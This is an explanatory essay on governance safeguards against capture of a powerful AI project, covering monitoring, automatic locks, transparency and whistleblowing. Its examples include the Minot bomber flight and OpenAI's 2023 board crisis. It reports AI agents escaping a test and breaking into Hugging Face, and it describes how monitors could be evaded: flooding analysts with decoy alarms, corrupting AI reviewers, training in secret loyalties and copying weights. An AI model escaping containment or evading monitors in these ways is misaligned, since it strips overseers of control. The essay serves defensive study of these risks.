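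Four groups should have checked what the missiles carried: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's ground chief and the flight crew. None did so properly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007) adds that a control center failed to consult a database that would have revealed the mistake. The next morning the navigator spot-checked only the pylon with the harmless missiles.

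The bomber landed at Barksdale at 11:23 a.m. The missiles sat unnoticed for nine hours, until a crew came to unload them, followed the checklist and found the warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. PBS (2007) reported that 36 hours had passed by then.

The official explanations differ. Major General Richard Newton, who presented the Air Force's findings, called it an isolated incident and blamed a lack of attention to detail, though he acknowledged that standards had eroded at both bases. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that crews had been taking shortcuts for a long time:

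- To save time, crews hooked up trailers during the first inspection, which should take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work starts.
- Staff had once marked harmless missiles with placards and orange cones. By 2007 they used a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon.
- The Air Force no longer required crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, although it still did so for the warheads of land-based missiles.

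The panel also questioned other crews, and some did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload meant physically checking it, which suggests the incident was not isolated. Inspectors had missed the decline, partly because some inspections required a base to prepare only one aircraft.

Approvals in an AI project could become a formality in the same way, because it is easy to tick a box without checking. The project could instead require the second person to enter a result they can get only by doing the check, such as the fingerprint that their own device calculates from a model file.

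### Why extra guards can lower security

Any one of the four groups at Minot could have caught the mistake. Three years earlier, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) had warned against taking comfort from that kind of backup. Responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he argued that adding guards could make a site less secure.

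Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's three reasons and tests them in a simulation. Guards may relax because they expect their colleagues to do the work, which Sagan called social shirking. Each new guard might also be working for the enemy. Similarly, an extra aircraft engine provides a backup but could catch fire and bring down the plane. Finally, people who feel safer may take more risks. In the simulation, disloyal guards could lower security, and shirking made this worse. Greater risk-taking did not lower security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to a disloyal guard.

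Disloyal guards are a real problem. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with the nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

Sagan illustrated shirking with invented numbers, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result depends on those numbers. Suppose a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an intruder. If n guards each have a chance p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Sagan's version, each extra guard lowers every guard's p by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied p by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard.

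| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies p by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies p by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found it implausible that six guards would achieve nothing, because many sites employ far more. He added that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible and can better withstand one traitor. Neither man had data on how much real guards shirk. At a panel recorded by CISAC (2017), a Stanford research centre, Sagan said the exchange had made them realise that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

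Anecdotes suggest that shirking can be serious even among experts. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman recalls NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman (2004) adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard if it gets in the way of their work.

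The members of a controlling group could share this tendency to wait for someone else, as free riding in ruling coalitions suggests. Giving each reviewer a different question would help. One could establish how much data left the storage system, another who requested the transfer, and a third whether the destination matches the one in the request. If all three are asked only "does this look all right?", each can rely on the other two to check carefully.

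### A thousand alarms for two breaches

Comparing the log with a list of approvals works only for actions that need approval. Administrators also use their special privileges for thousands of other things, such as changing settings, reading files and restarting servers, and software has to flag any that look suspicious.

Suppose an AI project logs 100,000 privileged actions a month, two of which are breaches. A monitor that catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of other actions would raise, on average, 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 real alarms and 0.01 × 99,998, or about 1,000, false ones. Only about one alarm in 530 would be real. False alarms far outnumber real ones because breaches are so rare, and would do so even if the monitor caught every breach.

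Checking these alarms at half an hour each takes about 500 hours a month, enough work for three people. Each analyst would clear about sixteen a day and find a real breach roughly once every seven weeks, so staying alert would be difficult. Keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If two analysts must examine each alarm, so that a corrupt one can't dismiss it alone, both staffing figures double. A plotter could also set off dozens of harmless alarms in the week before the real act, to fill the queue and teach the analysts to ignore that kind of alarm.

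Changing the monitor brings some other drawback. In the table, a stricter setting flags 0.1% of innocent actions but catches only 70% of breaches. The last two rows show the results of adding a second, equally good monitor, if the two make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | False alarms a month | Breaches caught, out of two |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,000 | 1.90 |
| One monitor on a stricter setting | 100 | 1.40 |
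| Two monitors, alarm if either flags an action | 1,990 | 1.995 |
| Two monitors, alarm only if both flag it | 10 | 1.81 |

If an alarm requires both monitors to agree, a plotter can prevent it by fooling only one of them. Two monitors built from similar software would probably also make the same mistakes.

A better approach is to watch fewer actions more closely. Perhaps 2,000 of the 100,000 actions touch the weights, the training process or the model specification. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, these produce only 20 false alarms a month, so two people can examine each one promptly. AI reviewers could sort the 980 or so alarms from the other actions.

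AI reviewers don't get bored, and they could read all 100,000 entries. But they have to be loyal to the whole group, and good performance doesn't prove that they are. A reviewer that secretly served one member could dismiss all 1,002 alarms, including the two real breaches, and still be right 99.8% of the time. If people rechecked a random 5% of its dismissals, they would have only a 5% chance of finding any particular breach.

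The group could use three AI reviewers from different developers and keep an alarm open unless all three agree to close it. A plotter would then have to corrupt all three. If each reviewer wrongly kept 2% of the false alarms open, people would have about 60 left to check each month, which is manageable. None of the three should be a product of the project they are watching, to avoid a common-cause failure. But outside models may be less capable than the project's own AI, and so easier for it to fool.

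### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Noticing a problem achieves little if the group can't act on it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within a week. The directors' complaints concerned honesty and oversight, not an attempt to capture the AI. Still, the episode shows that a small board can use its formal power against the head of a leading AI company and fail to keep him out.

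Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a judge ordered the company in July 2025 to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal. A jury heard testimony in spring 2026. Most of the witnesses had taken sides in 2023, and OpenAI says that Musk, who owns a rival company, is suing to harm a competitor.

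The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent directors, who relied on the company's leaders for much of what they knew. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley told the court that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

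Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). After several of them left the board, he gave the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He did not send it to Altman, because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

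Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not question the other people named in the memo, and said the idea had not occurred to him. In the memo, he accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before an internal safety board. When asked in 2025 whether the model had gone through that review, Sutskever said he didn't know. He still held his view of Altman, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

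Murati later supplied some firsthand evidence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she said in recorded testimony that Altman had told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman disputes the accusation of dishonesty. He told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised how the board handled his removal.

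On 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. McCauley testified that the directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever, who disagreed, recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, but it did not happen.

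More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, and Sutskever himself signed it. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, was in touch with Altman about his return while privately supporting the board's original decision. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following employee protests. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

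The board probably reversed itself because it could no longer run the company. Its vote was legally valid, but the staff were ready to follow Altman, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. One of the four directors who dismissed him had also withdrawn his support for the decision. In 2024 a law firm hired by the new board concluded that the old directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had rushed, without investigating fully or giving him a chance to respond. That finding favours Altman, but the inquiry began after his return. Sutskever also called the process rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

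A shared log could have settled some of this. All six directors could have looked up whether anyone had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. But a record of the company's actions would not have shown what Altman said to colleagues in private, and it would not have given the board enough power to retaliate unless the evidence had persuaded the staff.

In a more automated company, a mass resignation might no longer save a chief executive. Whoever controlled the computers could then win a power struggle, whatever the board had decided.

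### The time budget

Members can prevent capture only if

detection + agreement + execution < time until the act becomes irreversible.

The four times are easiest to compare if the clock starts at the first step that could appear in the log. Detection ends when someone with authority to respond understands what is happening. Agreement includes gathering evidence, finding the other members and voting. Execution lasts until the culprit can no longer complete the act, which can be long after the vote.

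The 1.1.1.1 incident shows how detection can use up the time available to respond. Microsoft moved to block the certificates 64 hours after the first public post about them. For nearly 54 of those hours, the right team at Cloudflare had not noticed the problem. The team then took 77 minutes to notify Microsoft, which took another nine hours to act.

Suppose a member secretly starts a 14-day training run that will make the next model obey that member above everyone else. On day 14 the model takes over the project's computers. An analyst working through the queue recognises the breach after four days, the members spend five days investigating and voting, and engineers need two days to stop the run and replace the member's staff. The response takes eleven days, so they succeed with three to spare. But if the member's staff resist for another five days, about as long as Altman was out of office,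 the response takes sixteen days and comes too late. If faster chips shortened the run to seven days, the group would act too late even without resistance.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a member starts copying them at 3 a.m. over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. The copy takes about 4 hours 27 minutes. The monitor raises an alarm within five minutes, and the analyst on duty takes an hour to confirm it. Reaching enough members and getting their votes takes four hours, and cutting the connection takes ten minutes. The table also shows what happens if the equipment limits outgoing data to a tenth of that speed.

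| Stage | Secret training run | Copying the weights | Copying at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 days | 1 h 5 min | 1 h 5 min |
| Agreement | 5 days | 4 h | 4 h |
| Execution | 2 days | 10 min | 10 min |
| Total response | 11 days | 5 h 15 min | 5 h 15 min |
| Time until irreversible | 14 days | 4 h 27 min | 44 h 27 min |
| Result | 3 days to spare | 48 minutes too late | 39 hours to spare |

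Slowing a breach down can help more than speeding up the response. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A limit like this also protects members of a controlling group from one another, provided no single member can raise it.

The group should plan for the longest it might take to notice and respond to a breach, rather than the average, because a plotter can choose when to act. That could be a holiday weekend when one member is on a plane and another is ill. The group also can't know exactly when an act becomes irreversible, so it needs a wide margin of time.

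### Automatic responses and votes

If a vote takes four hours and the danger arrives in two, software has to act before the vote ends. In the copying example, a program that cut the connection six minutes after copying began would limit the leak to about 2% of the weights. No AI company appears to have announced an automatic response that binds its own leaders, so the comparison below is based on reasoning rather than real cases.

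| Response | What it stops | What it can't do | How a member could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending one person's access | Further actions from that person's accounts | Stop accomplices, or AI agents already at work | Set off an alarm from a rival's account |
| Freezing computing power | Training runs and AI agents | Recall a copy that has already left | Halt a rival's project, or the monitors that run on the same computers |
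| Restoring an earlier model | Use of a model that someone has altered | Remove a secret loyalty that the earlier model already had | Bring back a version that the member tampered with |
| Voting | Anything the members have the power to enforce | Act within minutes | Call the vote while a rival is absent |

False alarms limit how much the group can automate. If each of the thousand false alarms a month locked the weights for two hours, the locks would total 2,000 hours in a month of about 720, and the weights would almost never be available. If only the 20 about the most sensitive actions triggered a lock, the weights would be unavailable for 40 hours, or less than 6% of the month. An automatic response should therefore have a narrow trigger, such as an attempt to copy the weights without approval.

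A plotter could exploit automatic suspension by getting rivals suspended before calling an unrelated vote. For example, the plotter might borrow a rival's laptop and try to copy the weights, causing the software to suspend the rival. If the rules count only active members, suspending two rivals out of five leaves three voters, and the plotter needs only one ally to win. Suspension should therefore remove a member's power to act on the AI but leave the right to vote, read the log and call a meeting. The number of votes required should not fall when someone is suspended.

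Suspending everyone's dangerous powers at once would be safer still. American stock exchanges do something similar when a leading share index falls 7% in a day. They normally halt all trading for fifteen minutes, whoever caused the fall. If an alarm about the weights locked them for all five members, a plotter would gain much less by framing a rival. A member who wanted to delay the project could still abuse the lock, so it should expire after 24 hours unless at least three members renew it. The log should also name whoever triggered the lock, and a member who triggered it repeatedly without good reason could lose the power to do so.

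Freezing computing power is more disruptive, especially if customers depend on the AI. The log, the alarms and the AI reviewers should run on separate computers so that they keep working during a freeze. A brief freeze of training runs could be automatic, but a person should decide whether to shut everything down.

Restoring an earlier model is the most dangerous of these responses to automate. Suppose a member planted a secret loyalty in version 12, and engineers unknowingly removed it while training version 13. A false alarm that restored version 12 would complete the capture. The members should examine one version as thoroughly as they can, agree in advance to fall back on it, and log its fingerprint. Restoring it should require a vote. They should also keep the suspect model as evidence, locked away from everyone.

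A short automatic lock followed by a vote combines speed with some protection against abuse. It also gives the accused member time to answer, which Altman did not get. The votes for locks and removals should follow different rules, because a lock lasts a day while a removal can be permanent. Other OpenAI directors besides Altman also had reason to worry about being removed. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had at one point supported removing Toner, whose October 2023 article he thought close to inappropriate, and that he had discussed her removal with Altman.

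### From the lock to the sanction

Once the weights are safe, the members can take a week or two to find out what happened. They should start with the original log entries and speak to everyone named in them, which the OpenAI directors did not do. The accused should see the evidence and reply to it. If the breach was a mistake, the member might lose direct access to the AI for a month. If it was an attempt at capture, the outside body responsible for removals should expel the member and pass the evidence to the police.

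A group needs to punish careless reviewers differently from plotters. After the Minot flight, the Air Force relieved several commanders and barred some airmen from handling nuclear weapons. But the Defense Science Board noted that the Pentagon had received credible warnings about its nuclear forces for at least a decade and had done little that lasted. Punishing the last people to skip a check would not have fixed a system in which skipping it had become normal. Reviewers who expect severe punishment also have a reason to hide their mistakes, so a group could be lenient with anyone who promptly reports a missed alarm.

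A removal takes effect only when the expelled member can no longer use the AI. The others have to cancel passwords, reassign the member's staff, stop any agents that the member started and issue new pieces of every shared key. They should list these steps in advance, because a member with two days' notice could use that time to copy whatever is still accessible. If a copy of the weights has already left the group's control, the remaining members may also have to warn people outside the group.

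## Preventing the whole group from acting together against everyone else

A log, approval rules and automatic locks protect the members of a controlling group from each other, but they don't protect anyone outside it. If all five members of a committee agree to use the AI to rig an election, every approval will be genuine and the log will be accurate, but nobody outside will hear about it. This would be joint capture, in which the members together use the AI to gain power that outsiders can't take back.

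### How mutual transparency could help conspirators

Mutual transparency might even make joint capture more likely, because it could reduce each conspirator's fear of being cut out by the others afterwards. Suppose a member's lawful position is worth 6 to them, and an equal share in a successful seizure of power would be worth 10. If the member sees a 50% chance that a colleague will later take everything, joining the plot is worth only 5, so the member declines. A good log and a strict approval rule might cut that chance to 10%, which raises the value of joining to 9, and the member accepts. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and they leave out conscience and the risk of failure.

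Research on dictatorships gives some support to this worry. Sharing power may help a regime survive, which can be terrible for its subjects. In Chile, nothing restrained the junta when its four members agreed.

Companies that fix prices also need to know what their partners are doing. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that publication had probably helped the firms avoid undercutting each other. Buyers could read the same figures but had no good way to punish the firms. By analogy, outsiders who can see what a controlling group does also need some power to respond.

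None of this justifies secrecy inside the group. A single member who captured the AI could use it against the public without anyone's consent, whereas a joint plot can fail if one member refuses and goes to the press. But members who share the profits may all be tempted to join such a plot, so the group needs outsiders who can see what it does.

### Whom to tell

In its section on preventing coups, Forethought gives a list of people who should be informed even when the information is too sensitive to publish:

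- a significant number of the AI project's employees
- officials in the executive branch of government
- members of the legislature, including several from every major party
- expert bodies, such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors

They should know what each version of the AI can do, including those that only the project uses. They should also know who uses the AI, for what and with how much computing power, and see the model specification, the safeguards against coups and the project's own estimate of the risk. Forethought proposes publishing redacted versions of much of this and having auditors check that the full versions are accurate and the redactions reasonable. Without that check, a legislator with no technical training would have to trust whatever the project handed over.

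Each of these audiences has a weakness. Leaders can dismiss employees, and auditors may lose their access if they annoy the company that grants it. Legislators from rival parties have the strongest motive to expose a plot, but they may not understand what they read.

Officials in the executive branch may belong to the controlling group. The essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* explains why company leaders who wanted to keep AGI for themselves would tell the president about it. If the president knew nothing, a whistleblower might persuade the White House to shut the project down. But if the leaders had already convinced the president that the project must stay out of Chinese hands, the president would first think the whistleblower was a traitor. If the group includes both company leaders and government officials, only the legislature, the courts and the public are clearly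 outside it.

The essay also notes that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, partly to protect its funding. Soviet spies found out anyway, so the secrecy was more effective against Congress than against the Soviet Union.

A deeper objection, from a reader's comment below the essay, is that whoever decides a superhuman AI's goals holds the power, so telling the president about the AI may simply hand that power to the president. The commenter adds that no existing institution can reliably combine the wishes of all humanity, so there is nobody obviously better to hand it to. This is a good reason not to inform only one powerful outsider. It is a weaker objection to informing several who distrust each other, since their job would be to stop an abuse, not to choose the AI's goals.

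### The danger of telling too many

There is a serious case for secrecy, because informed outsiders, like extra readers of the log, might pass secrets to a foreign government or a criminal. An AI that can find weaknesses in a country's power grid is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each informed outsider has a 5% chance of speaking out about an abuse they see and a 0.5% chance each year of leaking secrets to an enemy.

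| Informed outsiders | Chance that someone speaks out | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |

Expanding the group from five people to fifty adds a lot of protection, but expanding it to a hundred mostly increases the risk of leaks. This assumes that people decide independently. A law that made it a crime to discuss the project could silence all hundred at once, so it helps if some of them have legal protection for what they say, as legislators often do, or live in another country.

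The damage from a leak also depends on what outsiders have been told. A legislator who learns that the committee has changed whom the AI obeys has learned nothing that would help a terrorist. Forethought would therefore vary access to the AI itself by capability. Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, but few people should be able to use them. People who defend critical computer systems should get hacking capabilities before anyone else. Employees and auditors should be able to use AI that is good at AI research, because otherwise someone could use it to build an AI with a secret loyalty too sophisticated for them to find. Forethought would give the most people access to AI that helps with strategy, so that no person or party gets much better advice than its rivals.

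Forethought warns that denying everyone access to a dangerous capability works only if nobody can get around the restrictions, because one person who got around them would be the only one with the capability.

### Opening the research to the world

The AI 2040 transparency plan, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, goes much further than a list of informed people. It is part of a larger proposal in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each must verify what the other is doing. The two governments have no such agreement now. The plan compares three ways to run the datacenters where companies develop new AI.

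Under *total research transparency*, nearly all the research is public, including the algorithms, code and experimental records. The model weights and much of the training data stay private.

Under *filtered transparency*, researchers and auditors from both countries work inside a guarded boundary. Three things may leave: reports approved by both sides, model weights bound for datacenters that serve customers, and the researchers, who will remember much of what they learned inside.

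Under *algorithmic security*, the researchers and auditors may not leave or send any information out.

The planners prefer total research transparency. Their design sorts the information into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, some training data and other sensitive material. No human can look inside it.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, instructions to the AIs and the AIs' written reasoning. People outside the site can't read it directly, but they can ask for any part of it.
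- The transparent public database records everything that enters or leaves the site, including those requests and the answers.

A limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data lets the model's answers out but keeps people from extracting its weights, which are much larger than text. At that rate, a program of a million lines, at 40 bytes a line, would take 40 seconds to send. A model of 2 terabytes would take 23 days, even if nobody else used the connection. People would bid at auction for a share of that capacity, and whatever they extracted would go into a free public copy. Anyone could also buy computing time on the site and run experiments on unfinished models, as the companies' own researchers do.

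Joint capture would be much harder if American and Chinese monitors recorded every step in the training of each leading model and the public could examine the records. A group that wanted to train in a secret loyalty would have to hide it from everyone who might look, without knowing what they would look for. With filtered transparency, it would have to get past only a few overworked auditors, who might share its politics. Competitors could also copy the published methods, making it harder for one group to get far ahead. The planners think hidden loyalties could then survive only if the two governments colluded.

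The plan provides less openness once a model is in use. It would log work in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, but would keep only some records of ordinary use. It would allow complete privacy only for models less capable than the best ones. Members of a controlling group might therefore find ways to get political advice from a finished model unobserved, so a shared log of their conversations would still be useful.

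The obvious cost is that rivals would learn how to build better AI. The planners give very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects:

| Arrangement | Who can examine the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, and readers of their reports | About 47% |
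| Algorithmic security | Only the people confined to the site | About 14% |

The first figure is below 100%, presumably because some progress consists of better training data, which would stay inside. If the guesses are right, moving from filtered to total transparency would increase leaks by 20 percentage points. This is less than one might expect, because researchers who go home each night already take so much information with them. Locking them in would make a bigger difference. But the planners say they are not security experts and want security experts to make their own estimates, so the figures are weak evidence.

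The planners accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. With little transparency, government officials regulating AI would have to get technical advice from the companies they regulate. The planners would also slow the discovery of new algorithms, so there would be less to leak.

They admit two other drawbacks. A company that has to publish every result may avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests of whether its models misbehave, and try only to look safe. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably also oppose the plan, because the companies would lose their trade secrets and the government would be giving information to its rivals.

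A controlling group with bad intentions would have the strongest reasons to oppose total transparency, and it could give respectable ones, such as national security. Outsiders would therefore have to establish total transparency before any group became powerful enough to refuse it. *Training AGI in Secret* proposes smaller steps that companies could take sooner. They could publish their internal models' scores on standard tests, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models, and let employees publicly criticise, without approval, the company's safety case, which is a document explaining why the developer believes a system is safe.

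The essay answers fears of an arms race by arguing that rivals are already racing about as fast as they can, and that the Chinese government will probably learn about a secret American project anyway. The government could plausibly learn that the project exists and what the AI can do, but it is less likely to learn the detailed methods, which even the AI 2040 planners expect secrecy to protect to some extent.

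### Staff who speak out

When other safeguards fail, an employee may be the only person who can tell the public. Forethought therefore wants employees to have secure ways to report concerns and protection against retaliation. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company is retaliating.

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

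OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish details. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

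The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

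In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest model to the press. They said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and they feared that OpenAI might use the affair to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.

Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch side with the researchers in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). They point out that on 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors, and the dismissals came two days after he signed. The three writers conclude that a company under voluntary rules shares what it likes and hides the rest. They help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but they may still be right.

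The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that guards dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information and must be able to dismiss people who break them. No one has suggested that OpenAI's leaders were planning a capture. But leaders who were planning one could use the same explanation to remove an employee who talked to the auditors, and outsiders would find it just as hard to check.

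An independent reviewer could deal with part of this problem. Before a project dismissed anyone whose job included talking to auditors, the reviewer would see the evidence in confidence and hear the employee's side. Meanwhile, the project could suspend the employee's access to the AI to stop any real leak. Auditors should also be free to contact any employee, so that they don't lose touch with the staff when a single contact leaves. A draft bill in Congress would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Company leaders could not fire these evaluators.

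Staff are also protected for now because they are hard to replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that a few elite researchers have extraordinary influence over their companies and pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation, although the company says its policy is based on what it sees in its own technology.

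More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for slower development. When a researcher at Anthropic resigned and attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his concerns.

Staff influence restrains joint capture, probably more than any written protection for whistleblowers would, but it will fade if AI takes over the research. Staff would do better to use it now to secure rules that do not depend on it, such as a right for auditors to stay on the premises.

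### An AI that refuses

If AI replaces the soldiers and engineers who might have refused an order, perhaps the AI could refuse instead. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, its name for the model specification of its AI, Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes its statement that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee refusing to break antitrust law.

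Forethought would add an alarm, so that an AI asked to help with a coup would refuse and also alert independent people outside the project. The alert could reach outsiders even if every human in the controlling group was part of the plot. But the AI could accuse innocent people, since lobbying, election campaigns and military planning can all resemble a grab for power. Recipients would therefore need a way to check the facts discreetly before acting.

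Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. This passage would be hard for any model to apply well, because a plotter doesn't have to mention a coup. Five members could split the work into hundreds of ordinary requests, such as drafting an emergency law or listing the officers who command each base, and give them to separate copies of the model.

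A more fundamental objection is that whoever controls training can change what the AI refuses to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of amending the constitution or who must approve changes. He also thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult, because the document will certainly need them.

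Claude is not supposed to resist such a change, either. In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, explained that Claude's first priority is not to undermine Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down or train a new model. Anthropic has a good reason for this order, since training could give a model mistaken or dangerous values without anyone noticing, and a model that resisted all correction would be a much bigger threat. But a controlling group could therefore respond to a refusal by training a more obedient successor. The word "legitimate" leaves the model some room to object, though the group would presumably describe its decision as legitimate.

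An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, questions where Anthropic's authority to give an AI a constitution comes from. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, objects in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the document gives users no rights and has no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. Both criticisms bear on joint capture, because a country's constitution restrains its government partly through courts and voters that the government does not control, and Anthropic's constitution has no equivalent.

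An AI's refusal to help the group is still useful if outsiders can see how the model is trained. If retraining the model to obey takes two weeks, and legislators and auditors are automatically told about every new training run and every change to the model specification, the refusal gives them two weeks' warning. Without those notices, it only delays the plot. The company could also be required to get an outside body's approval before changing the specification's passage on concentrated power, while remaining free to amend everything else. No AI company appears to have accepted such a limit. The limit would also have to cover versions of the model trained without the specification, or the group could use one of those instead.

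### The argument that concentrated power may be safer

Some people doubt that spreading power more widely would help. An essay published online in 2026 argues that it may be safest for very few people to control the first superhuman AI, provided their control is secure.

The argument begins with the claim that most people, including most powerful people, wish others well on balance and behave worst when they feel threatened. Past rulers had to compete for power, and many faced death if they lost it. Flatterers misled them, and they took from their subjects because they needed the wealth. A ruler with a loyal superhuman AI would have no rivals to fear, an honest adviser, and so much wealth that generosity would cost almost nothing. On this view, such a ruler would probably become a better person over decades or centuries.

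The writer is more worried about the alternative, which is distributing advanced AI widely. If many people had AIs that could invent weapons and build better AIs, any one of them might attack first, and defenders would have to be ready for every new weapon. Preventing such attacks might require surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide distribution was supposed to avoid.

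The writer cautiously estimates a 90–99% chance of a good outcome if one person gains secure control, and a 1–10% chance that the person turns out to be truly horrible. A small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and safer still if it answered to a democratic process. The writer would rather slow or pause AI development, and stresses that few people have studied the question.

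The essay is most persuasive about the danger of weapons. Giving everyone an AI that could design a plague would be reckless, and dividing power among hostile rivals can be worse than leaving it with one decent government.

The claim about human nature is much weaker. Nobody has held the kind of power the essay describes, so history can neither support nor refute it. Stalin became more murderous after he defeated his rivals, but the writer could answer that he still feared plots and that a ruler with superhuman protection would not. That may be true, but testing it would require giving someone power that nobody could take back.

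Even a 1% chance of permanent rule by a truly horrible person is a very large risk. The estimate could easily be too low because, as the writer accepts, struggles for control of AI favour bad people and make them worse. Decent people might also cling to power for ordinary reasons. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a hypothetical case in which leaders took reckless risks while building the AI. They fear that they will face trial if they give up power, so they ask the AI how to avoid it.

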